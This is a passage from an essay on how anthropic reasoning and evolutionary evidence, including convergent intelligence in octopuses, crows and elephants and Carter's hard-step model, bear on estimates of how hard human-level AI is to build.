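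SIA's preference for the easy scenario has the same form, with 10^1000 in place of a trillion. Someone who finds the philosopher absurd has a reason to distrust that factor too. If we give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA implies that we should be certain we live in one. A commenter in the online discussion *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blamed this result on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA.

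Neal thinks the objection conflates two ways theories can differ: in how densely observers are scattered and in how large the universe is. He defends the philosopher on differences in density by imagining that a dozen creatures live inside every star, including the sun, whether or not the star has planets with life.

Suppose these star-dwellers are undecided between a theory on which civilisations arise around every star and one on which they arise around 1 star in 100. They look at Earth and find people. The star-dwellers would have existed either way, so there is no selection effect for them, and they can conclude that the first theory is 100 times as likely as the second. People on Earth who talk to them have the same information and ought to agree. Under SIA they do, but under SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers, they see no reason to change their minds.

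A defender of SSA can restore the agreement by putting both kinds of creature in the reference class. But star-dwellers must then start out favouring the theory with fewer civilisations, only because being a star-dweller is less surprising if that theory is true. Neal considers this as presumptuous as what the philosopher believes.

Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in density, so SIA's best defence applies to them. A star-dweller in the sun who discovered one civilisation on Earth would treat it as evidence favouring Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 to 1. Neal has no such defence for theories that differ in the size of the universe. He admits that a trillionfold preference for the theory with the larger universe seems unreasonable to most people, though he sees no clear grounds for rejecting it.

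### Humans arrived late

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers have evidence that matches ours. Our evidence includes the fact that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations overall, but few that had taken as long as we did. SIA therefore doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible.

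To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that 1 in 5 civilisations arise as late as ours if intelligence evolves slowly, but only 1 in 1,000 do if it evolves quickly.

| Scenario | Planets that produce a civilisation | Civilisations as late as ours | Weight under SSA | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and reliable | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Slow but fairly reliable | 50% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
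| Hard Intelligence | 1 in 10^1000 | 20% | 0.2 | 2 × 10^-1001 |

SSA uses the share of civilisations that resemble ours, while SIA uses the share of all planets with life that produce a civilisation like ours. Under both rules, our late arrival is evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve. Only SIA distinguishes the slow scenario from Hard Intelligence, and it favours an intermediate difficulty at which intelligence often evolves but usually takes several billion years. The dates of particular evolutionary steps provide more information, which is most important for someone who uses SSA.

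### The silence of the sky

We see no sign of other civilisations, although one species might spread across most of the galaxy in only about ten million years. Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever barriers lie between lifeless matter and a civilisation visible from a distance. The filter may come before intelligence, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or after it, if civilisations destroy themselves or cannot travel between the stars.

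Without SIA, the silence is some evidence that intelligence is rare. A co-author of Shulman and Bostrom's paper said in the same online discussion that we could assume intelligence evolves in fewer than 1% of star systems like ours, and gave the silence as one reason.

SIA favours a late filter. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, and you give the other 0.1% to the hypothesis that it evolves on one planet in a hundred but never spreads. The second hypothesis implies ten billion times as many civilisations like ours, so after applying SIA it is about ten million times as likely as the first, and the conclusion is again that intelligence is easy to evolve.

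Although SIA supports the premise that intelligence is easy to evolve, it helps the argument about AI less than it first appears, because it may also count against AI powerful enough to cross the galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom report this argument from Katja Grace, who studied how SIA interacts with the Great Filter. She reasoned that advanced AI would probably be good at overcoming obstacles to interstellar travel. If many civilisations reach our stage and none of them spreads, perhaps such AI is harder to build than it looks. The argument is weaker if there are other plausible explanations for why we see no other civilisations, such as a policy among advanced ones of hiding from newcomers.

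### The simulation argument

The calculations so far assume that we really live in an old and apparently empty galaxy. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if computers can support conscious minds, advanced civilisations might run so many simulations of people that simulated observers with experiences like ours would vastly outnumber the original ones. Anyone who accepts SIA should multiply even a small probability that this happens by the enormous number of simulated observers, and will end up almost certain of being in a simulation.

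That changes how common intelligence should be under SIA. The number of simulated observers depends on how much matter and energy civilisations can turn into computers. Once there are enough civilisations to claim most of it, further ones add few observers. Intelligence could therefore evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the universe's resources go unused. Simulations on this scale would also require very advanced computing, so the argument raises the probability that AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom think this arguably makes Grace's point moot.

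SIA gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability in all of these applications. The late arrival of humans, the lack of any sign of alien civilisations and the simulation argument affect only how easily intelligence evolves in the scenario SIA favours. The result is therefore about as reliable as SIA itself, and Shulman concedes that accepting SIA requires a good deal of "counterintuitive bullet-biting".

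### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA avoids the philosopher's extreme confidence, but it has no rule for choosing the reference class, and the choice can change what it implies about evolution. If the class is evolved intelligent beings, the two scenarios remain equally likely. Suppose instead that the class includes every animal that has experiences, and that such animals are equally common in both scenarios. On a planet with a civilisation, perhaps one such animal in a billion has human-level intelligence. Roughly one member of the class in a billion is therefore like us under Non-hard Intelligence, compared with about one in 10^1009 under Hard Intelligence. SSA would then favour Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, just as SIA does.

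One can exclude other animals from the reference class on the grounds that a snail, for example, can't wonder how hard it was to evolve. But then one has to decide how much of this ability an animal needs to be included, and that decision affects the answer to a factual question about evolution that shouldn't depend on it. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a starting probability in ordinary statistics, which also varies from person to person. Neal replies that a starting probability expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if it expresses anything.

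SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument when the reference class is all humans who will ever live. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. That position is 1,000 times as probable if there will be 200 billion humans in total as if there will be 200 trillion, so SSA shifts your beliefs strongly towards early extinction. SIA cancels this shift exactly, which some philosophers consider its main attraction.

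### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal proposes using neither rule. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, starts from the standard principle that you should use all your evidence. You take everything you remember, however trivial, and work out how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. You leave out the fact that this person is you.

In the coin toss, suppose each person God creates has a tiny probability ε of having your memories. Before you see a room number, the probability that someone has them is about 10ε after heads and 1,000ε after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. After you see that your room is one of the first ten, only people in those rooms could have your memories. The probability is then about 10ε either way, so heads and tails are equally likely. This reasoning gives the same answers as SIA without requiring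 a reference class.

The match holds as long as a second person with your exact memories is unlikely to exist. Neal estimates that a brain could hold at least 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories. A universe with 10^1000 planets is far too small to repeat one by chance, so his method also favours Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000. In an infinite universe, however, someone with your memories would exist under both scenarios, so the method, taken literally, would be neutral between them. Neal warns that reasoning about infinite universes needs great care because they upset so many ordinary assumptions, including ethical ones.

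He also applies the method to the silence of the sky. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises on Earth if no other species interferes, and suppose that whatever raises p makes other civilisations more common in the same proportion. The expected number of species that would have reached us or revealed themselves by now is fpV. Here f reflects how often civilisations spread or communicate, and V measures the opportunities other species have had. The probability that you exist and see an empty sky is then

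p × e^(−fpV)

The first factor increases as intelligence becomes easier to evolve, but the second decreases because another species would probably have arrived first. Their product is greatest when fpV = 1. In the table, f and V are fixed and p varies.

| Expected number of species that would have interfered (fpV) | Weight compared with the best case |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
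| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0012 |

Neal's method favours intelligence being common enough that about one other species might have reached us by now. At this value, there is a 37% chance of seeing nobody, so it is unsurprising that we see nobody. This is compatible with intelligence needing considerable luck on each planet, since V may include a great many planets, but not with odds like 1 in 10^1000.

### Armstrong's approach through decisions

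Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in 2011 that we can set aside the dispute over probabilities. In his anthropic decision theory, people in identical situations recognise that they will all make the same choice. They pick the one with the best overall result, using only the ordinary probability of each world.

The best choice depends on what Beauty values. If she cares about her total winnings, she accepts the bet, because tails pays her $2 twice. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she refuses, because tails counts as a gain of $2 and heads as a loss of $3. She acts as if she accepted SIA in the first case and SSA in the second, but she gives the coin a probability of 1/2 in both.

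The same holds for civilisations deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations if intelligence is easy to evolve and one if it is hard, and the two cases are equally probable. Each civilisation that prepares gains 1 unit of value in the easy case and loses 10 in the hard case. Someone who cares about the total expects a gain of 495 units and prepares, while someone who cares about the average expects a loss of 4.5 and does not, even though they agree on the probabilities.

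Armstrong's approach is useful for choosing a policy, but it doesn't show a forecaster how to update on human existence when estimating the probability of human-level AI by some date. It also explains that betting arguments have failed to settle that question because they depend on an assumption about whose winnings count.

### Dividing by the chance of success

The selection effect is also a problem for the evolution anchor, because Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP covers only one planet, where evolution succeeded. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil pointed out that evolution may have run on many planets and produced general intelligence on very few. If each planet succeeds with probability p, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take 1/p planets on average, so the expected compute would be 10^41/p FLOP.

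For p = 10^-6, this gives 10^41 / 10^-6 = 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt give the same range, 10^41 to 10^47, for the effect of Erdil's objection. This correction is manageable, since it would add about eleven years at the growth rate of effective compute that Cotra expected, or about six years at the rate that Epoch later measured. For p = 10^-1000, the result is 10^1041 FLOP, which no physical computer could perform. The anchor would then no longer be an upper bound on anything engineers might do.

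A commenter replied that dividing by p exaggerates the problem, because one long search can build on what it has already found and is therefore much more useful than many parallel searches from which only the best result is kept. If Earth was one lucky planet out of N, correcting for that luck might then mean multiplying the estimated computation by far less than N. Erdil agreed that the correction should grow more slowly than N. But he answered that N has no known limit, since the universe may be infinite, and that any correction that keeps growing with N has no known limit either.

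Erdil later estimated how much computation a longer search might save, using a model of Hanson's in which intelligence requires n hard steps, each expected to take much longer than the planet stays habitable. As long as the chance of completing all the steps in time T is small, it is proportional to T^n. If that chance is p, a search only has to run about (1/p)^(1/n) times as long to make success 1/p times as likely. Erdil put p at roughly 10^-20, based on Hanson's estimate of the distance between expanding civilisations. The table applies the formula to the anchor of 10^41 FLOP.

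| Hard steps | Total if p = 10^-20 | Total if p = 10^-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^61 FLOP | 10^1041 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^51 FLOP | 10^541 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^43 FLOP | 10^141 FLOP |

With ten steps, which is close to Hanson's estimate, odds of 1 in 10^20 raise the compute needed only a hundredfold. But if p is as low as 10^-1000, the anchor still fails, so anyone relying on it needs an independent reason to think that p is not that small. SIA would supply one, but Erdil does not think SIA is justified.

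The relevant p also excludes luck before the first animals, because Cotra's count begins there and engineers don't have to recreate the origin of life. Suppose a planet has a 10^-20 chance of producing a civilisation, but 10^-18 of this is the chance of getting as far as simple animals. Cotra's total should then be divided only by the remaining factor of 1 in 100, which gives 10^43 FLOP even without any saving from a longer search. If the chance of getting as far as simple animals were instead 1 in 100 and the remaining factor were 10^-18, the corrected total would be 10^59 FLOP. Our existence and the lack of any sign of other civilisations are equally compatible with both cases.

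## What do other intelligent animals show?

Several groups of animals evolved complex learning and tool use separately from our own ancestors. This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the earliest nervous systems to brains like a crow's. It is weaker evidence about how hard it was to get from there to human-level intelligence, which only one lineage has reached. It also can't rule out luck that came before the lineages separated.

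### Traits that our existence does not require

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we learn little about how easily a trait evolves by finding it in our own lineage if observers need that trait to exist. But people could exist even if octopuses were no cleverer than clams, so this selection effect doesn't guarantee that we will find clever octopuses. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is therefore better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than anything in the human line.

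In the sonar example from Shulman and Bostrom, a single discovery on Earth favoured the hypothesis that sonar is common by 100 to 1. Repeated origins are stronger evidence. Suppose three lineages outside our own have evolved complex learning and tool use. If planets with simple animals produce three such lineages on average, the chance of finding exactly three is about 22%. If they produce one lineage per hundred planets, the chance is about 1 in 6 million. Three cases favour the first hypothesis by more than a million to one. This calculation treats the lineages as independent trials, so it exaggerates the evidence if they all inherited the same unlikely trait from a common ancestor.

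Shulman and Bostrom add that the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. Suppose someone gives 10% to a barrier before the first nervous systems, 10% to one between those and crow-level intelligence, and 10% to one between crows and humans. If evidence from convergent evolution rules out only the middle barrier, the total falls from 30% to about 22%.

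### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Earthworms also descend from it. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. In 2009, Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman described wild octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assembled them into a shelter. The shells gave no protection while being carried, so the octopuses seemed to be carrying them for later use.

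The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. She may have relied partly on an inherited habit rather than on insight alone, because Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild crows of the same species often bend their stick tools. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found in 2009 that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks. An inherited habit doesn't explain this, since rooks rarely if ever use tools in the wild.

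Elephants are closer relatives, sharing a common ancestor with us about 100 million years ago. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss painted a white cross on the heads of three Asian elephants and gave them a large mirror. One, Happy, repeatedly touched the mark, which she could see only in the mirror. The other two did not. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes elephants as comparable to great apes, based on their tool use, number sense, empathy and performance in the mirror test.

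The octopus is evidence about the longest stretch of evolution, because its ancestors separated from ours when brains had barely begun to evolve. Elephants inherited a mammalian cortex from an ancestor they share with us, so their intelligence is evidence only about how easy the later steps were.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

How far back the evidence from crows reaches depends on how much of their brain design they inherited from the ancestor they share with us. In mammals, the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles reasoning, has six layers of neurons, while birds have clumps of neurons instead. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute about whether both structures came from that ancestor. Harvey Karten mapped the circuits of adult birds in the 1960s, found that they resembled those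 of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the neocortex and the main bird structure, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 revisited the question with newer methods. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. To label the neurons that form at a given time, they injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells absorb into their DNA. In all three species, sensory information passes through three kinds of excitatory neuron. One kind receives it from a relay deep in the brain, another combines it, and a third sends the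 result elsewhere.

The neurons in this circuit form in a different order in mice and chicks. In the mouse, deep-layer neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the combining neurons form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first. The DVR also grows from a lower part of the pallium that in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and areas that process smell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, matched closely between chick and mouse, but most excitatory neurons did not. The researchers concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

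That conclusion assumes, as they state openly, that inherited circuits keep the same programme of development. A second team, led by Bastienne Zaremba and Henrik Kaessmann, built the cell atlas in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* and found a reason for caution. Two regions of the bird brain that start in different places in the embryo end up with similar gene activity, so a neuron's birthplace doesn't always determine what it becomes. Some excitatory neurons in another region, the mesopallium, resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. According to AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*, Zaremba thinks these probably do have a common origin.

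The third team, which included Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, trained deep-learning models on enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, they found the same resemblance between mesopallial and deep-layer neurons. Specialists still disagree about the overall result. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's view.

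The dispute matters less to the evolutionary argument than it seems to. Geckos also have a three-part circuit of this kind, but they don't make tools. So even if the common ancestor already had the basic circuit, birds and mammals each had to develop it much further. How much of the design they started with is still uncertain.

### Counting neurons

Researchers underestimated birds partly because bird brains are small. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a method of counting neurons that involves dissolving a brain into a soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Using this method, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird brains* explains that these birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. Neuron counts appear to matter for behaviour,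 since *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which birds with more neurons in the pallium were more inventive.

The human brain is less unusual than its size suggested. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Paul Manger and Jon Kaas report that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that the proportion of those neurons in the cortex is typical of primates. It does have more neurons than any other primate brain, about three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The table gives approximate counts from several research groups.

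| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or pallium in birds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Raven | 2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

If a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, the last stage of human evolution may have needed more of the existing parts but little new design. We would expect this if a smooth path led to human-level intelligence. The lucky step might instead have come earlier, when primates first evolved densely packed neurons, but parrots and songbirds evolved dense packing too.

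Neuron counts don't show how the neurons are connected, though, and they don't reliably rank species by intelligence. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than they appear, intelligence must depend heavily on something besides the number of neurons.

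### The case for a fluke

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in *Wonderful Life* (1989) what would happen if we replayed the tape of life. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 500 million years old, which contains many strange animals whose lines later died out. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed, so he expected a different group to survive each time. One of the animals, *Pikaia*, seemed to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or mammals. Gould thought a replay would be extremely unlikely to produce anything like human intelligence.

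Biologists have since replayed evolution on a small scale. Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria in 1988 and has kept them evolving, freezing samples along the way. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from the frozen samples, the ability appeared again only in bacteria from later generations of that population, and never in the original strain. Earlier mutations with no obvious connection to citrate had made the ability possible.

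The biologist Ernst Mayr applied similar reasoning to intelligence in a published debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1990s. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and said that only one had the intelligence to build a civilisation, while eyes had evolved at least 40 times. He argued that if high intelligence were about as useful and easy to evolve as eyes, it should have appeared more than once. Sagan replied that any creature able to build a radio telescope should count, however little it resembled a human. There might be many routes to such a creature, and their combined probability could be substantial even if each was unlikely.

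Isolated land masses strengthen Mayr's case. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver pointed out that Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand were each largely cut off from Africa for tens of millions of years and had their own animals. None produced a technological species, although South America had monkeys for much of that time.

### What convergence proves

The best-known opponent of Gould's view is Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess Shale was one of Gould's sources. Later research placed many of the deposit's strange animals close to familiar groups, which made it weaker evidence that chance decided which groups survived. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris collected hundreds of cases of convergence, including the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and argued that evolution has only a limited number of good solutions. He concluded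 that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like Earth, although he suspected that such planets were very rare.

A long list of convergences doesn't prove this by itself. The philosopher Russell Powell argued in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that a repeated outcome counts against contingency only if the lineages reached it without relying on the same inherited mechanisms. Eyes are a mixed case, because animals with very different eyes use related light-sensitive proteins (opsins) and some of the same regulatory genes. Powell thought that brains that can use vision to represent surrounding objects had evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), and that this was probably a regular outcome of animal evolution. He was much more doubtful about human-style technology and culture, which have evolved only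 once.

However, we might be the only species on Earth with human-level intelligence even if it is fairly easy to evolve from ape- or crow-level intelligence. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and helped drive many large animals to extinction, possibly including the other human species. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet. Even if humans had not interfered, a second species would have had little time to evolve. Suppose one lineage somewhere on Earth reaches human level every 50 million years on average. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so the chance that another lineage would have reached human level since we appeared is about 0.6%.

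The same point weakens Lineweaver's argument, because if an Australian species had developed technology first, its members would probably be asking these questions instead of us. Four failures would be weak evidence anyway, since even if each land mass had a 10% chance of producing a technological species, all four would fail about two times in three. The single appearance of human-level intelligence is therefore evidence that it is not very easy to evolve, but it leaves the Hard Intelligence scenario open.

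### Could a crow's intelligence scale up?

Crows and octopuses may be clever in ways that could never lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily adapt to other tasks. If an octopus brain runs on algorithms like these, we can learn little about AI from its evolution. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* raises a specific doubt about birds, claiming that they lack pyramidal neurons, whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian brain, and so need more neurons for the same computation.

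The resemblance between bird and mammal circuits makes a hidden dead end less likely, at least for birds. Crows and octopuses also face more ordinary limits. Flight restricts how heavy a bird's brain can be, and most octopuses die within a year or two, which leaves little time for learning. But nobody has seen a crow's brain design at a hundred times its present size, so a dead end remains possible. Shulman therefore leaves three explanations open: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, there is a hard step somewhere above the level of crows and octopuses, or our distant common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

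### Luck in the shared ancestor

Every animal in the comparison inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. If that is right, convergence among animals with nervous systems can't show whether a good neuron is easy for evolution to find. Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued in 2014 that comb jellies, a group of simple marine animals, evolved neurons separately. Biologists still dispute this, and comb jellies have no brains.

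The shared luck could also be less visible, such as an obscure gene that had no obvious effect at first but later made large brains possible. For vertebrates, one candidate is whole-genome doubling early in their history. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* sorts brain cells into 141 to 241 clusters for each of four vertebrates, but only 23 for amphioxus, a small marine relative of the vertebrates. Part of the difference may come from sampling, since the amphioxus data covered only about 5,600 cells. Octopuses are also capable of complex learning and tool use, but their ancestors split off long before the vertebrate doublings, and their genome shows no sign of its own doubling. These abilities therefore do not depend on that particular accident.

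The evidence from octopuses doesn't rule out luck in the wormlike ancestor, or in conditions that all life on Earth shares, such as its geology and the layout of the Solar System. Most of this luck would be irrelevant to engineers, because writing software doesn't require recreating conditions such as a stable climate. Luck in the evolution of neurons is a more serious possibility. Computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the models could be missing some subtle feature that matters.

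### The age of the dinosaurs

Birds and mammals might also share a more recent piece of luck. Older charts of fossil brains suggest that maximum brain size relative to body size stopped increasing during the age of the dinosaurs and began increasing again when an asteroid impact ended that age 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had kept clever animals from evolving, crows and elephants would owe their intelligence to the same impact as we do, so they would not be independent evidence.

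The fossil record does not fit this story well:

- In 2011, Timothy Rowe, Thomas Macrini and Zhe-Xi Luo scanned the skulls of two early relatives of mammals from about 190 million years ago. Their brains were already much larger for their size than those of their predecessors, mainly in areas concerned with smell.
- Amy Balanoff and colleagues found in 2013 that several dinosaurs closely related to birds had relative brain sizes as large as that of *Archaeopteryx*, one of the earliest known birds.
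- Ornella Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2022 that mammals' relative brain size fell for about ten million years after the impact, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Larger brains came later, in several groups separately.
- Daniel Ksepka and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the exceptional brains of parrots and crows evolved relatively recently.

Relative brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the reverse order of their cognitive ability. Neuron counts might be a better measure, but fossils don't preserve neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus* had about 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, as many as a baboon. Kai Caspar and colleagues replied in 2024 that the number was probably far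 lower, between about 250 million and 1.7 billion.

The extinction may still have mattered, because it opened habitats in which large mammals and modern birds could spread. We can't use octopuses to check, because their brains leave almost no fossils and the impact devastated the oceans too. But if dinosaurs did hold intelligence back, they did so by eating or outcompeting the animals that might have become clever, which would make intelligence rare but no harder to design.

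### Hard to design or rarely worth the cost

A trait can be rare because workable designs are hard to find or because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. If human-level intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, it might be a net advantage on every planet but so hard to find that evolution rarely produces it. Or evolution might find it wherever it is a net advantage, which is on only one planet in a million. The two cases look the same in the fossil record, but only the difficulty of finding a design bears directly on AI.

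Large brains need a lot of energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that energy use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, so a brain's energy needs rise roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. At her figure of roughly 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a human brain needs about 500 kilocalories a day, compared with about 200 for a gorilla's. Other great apes may not be able to find enough food to support a larger brain. Herculano-Houzel has suggested that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

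Intelligence also slows maturation, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. The benefits also depend on the animal's body and way of life. Dolphins have no hands for making tools. Octopuses have eight capable arms but live mostly alone and never meet their parents, so they can't pass on what they learn to their young. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes two leading explanations of primate intelligence, the demands of finding food and the demands of living in groups, and an animal that faces neither gains little from intelligence to offset its drawbacks.

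Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, and after only two generations the two lines differed in relative brain size by about 9%. Large-brained females did better in a test of learning about numbers, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Larger brains were therefore not hard to evolve. The guppies already had the necessary variation, but natural selection had not favoured it because the disadvantages were too great.

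Engineers work under different constraints from evolution. They can supply a computer with electricity, give it years of training data and reward it for intelligence alone. If human-level intelligence is rare among animals mainly because its disadvantages usually outweigh its benefits, its rarity is no reason to expect building AI to be either hard or easy, because evolution would hardly have searched for designs that gave animals no net advantage.

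A better test is to look at lineages where intelligence was an advantage. Neanderthals separated from our ancestors perhaps 600,000 years ago, and both lines then evolved some of the largest brains relative to body size of any human species, by different evolutionary paths. Our existence did not require Neanderthal brains to grow, so the fact that they did suggests that early humans could evolve larger brains without much luck. It doesn't show how much luck it took for the common ancestor of the two lines to evolve.

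## What does the timing of evolution say about luck?

Human intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the planet may stay habitable for complex life for only about another billion years. In a simple statistical model, these dates are compatible with a handful of extremely unlikely events on the way to human intelligence, but not with hundreds. The dates don't show how unlikely each event was, so a single one could still have had odds of 1 in 10^1000.

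### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time that intelligent observers took to evolve on Earth, about 5 billion years, with the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen. The pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so he saw no reason for the two times to be within a factor of two of each other.

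Carter then considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet like Earth lasted forever. Biologists can't calculate this average, so it could be almost any length of time. If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence, because only a small part of the possible range is near the Sun's lifetime.

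The remaining possibility is that intelligence takes far longer to evolve, on average, than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then never produce it. On the few that did, it would have to appear before the star made the planet uninhabitable, so observers would usually find that they had evolved late in the available time, as we did. Carter accepted this explanation and concluded that civilisations are rare even on planets like Earth.

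The dates alone are strong evidence against a short average wait for intelligence, but they barely distinguish a moderate wait from an extremely long one. Suppose intelligence depends on one random event on a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion years, and that it appears after 4.4 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves, this date is about 300 times less probable if the average wait is 550 million years than if it is extremely long. But it is only about 1.4 times less probable if the average wait is 5.5 billion years, in which case intelligence would evolve on 63% of habitable planets like this one. Carter favors an extremely long wait mainly because he assumes that waits of very different lengths are about equally plausible to begin with.

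### The hard-step model

Carter proposed that evolution had to complete several steps in order, and that some of them were hard, meaning they were expected to take much longer than the planet stays habitable. Erdil's correction to the evolution anchor includes hard steps like these. Carter's model leaves out easy steps, which happen soon after they become possible.

Suppose there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time T. Once the earlier steps are complete, each step has the same small chance of happening in any year. The chance of completing all n by time t is then proportional to t^n. Dividing by the chance of completing them by T gives the probability that a successful planet finished by time t:

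P(finished by t, given success by T) = (t/T)^n

The expected waiting times cancel out, so the dates on a successful planet do not depend on how hard the steps were.

A hard step is about equally likely to happen in any year, so every set of dates in the right order is about equally probable. The dates are therefore distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after intelligence appears, so on average it is as long as the gaps between steps.

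Robin Hanson explained this in 1998 with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times are about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell from these times which of the other three was hardest.

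The hard locks look alike in the successful attempts because anyone who spent long on one ran out of time. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts, though there would be far fewer of them. Individual gaps still vary a good deal, and in Hanson's example only about three and a half minutes remain at the end.

### How many hard steps fit the dates?

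If Earth will be habitable for 5.5 billion years in all, about 80% of that time has passed. The table gives the chance that a successful planet finishes at least this early, and the average time it has left.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing in the first 80% | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.4 billion years |
| 7 | 0.21 | 690 million years |
| 20 | 0.012 | 260 million years |
| 100 | 2 × 10^-10 | 54 million years |

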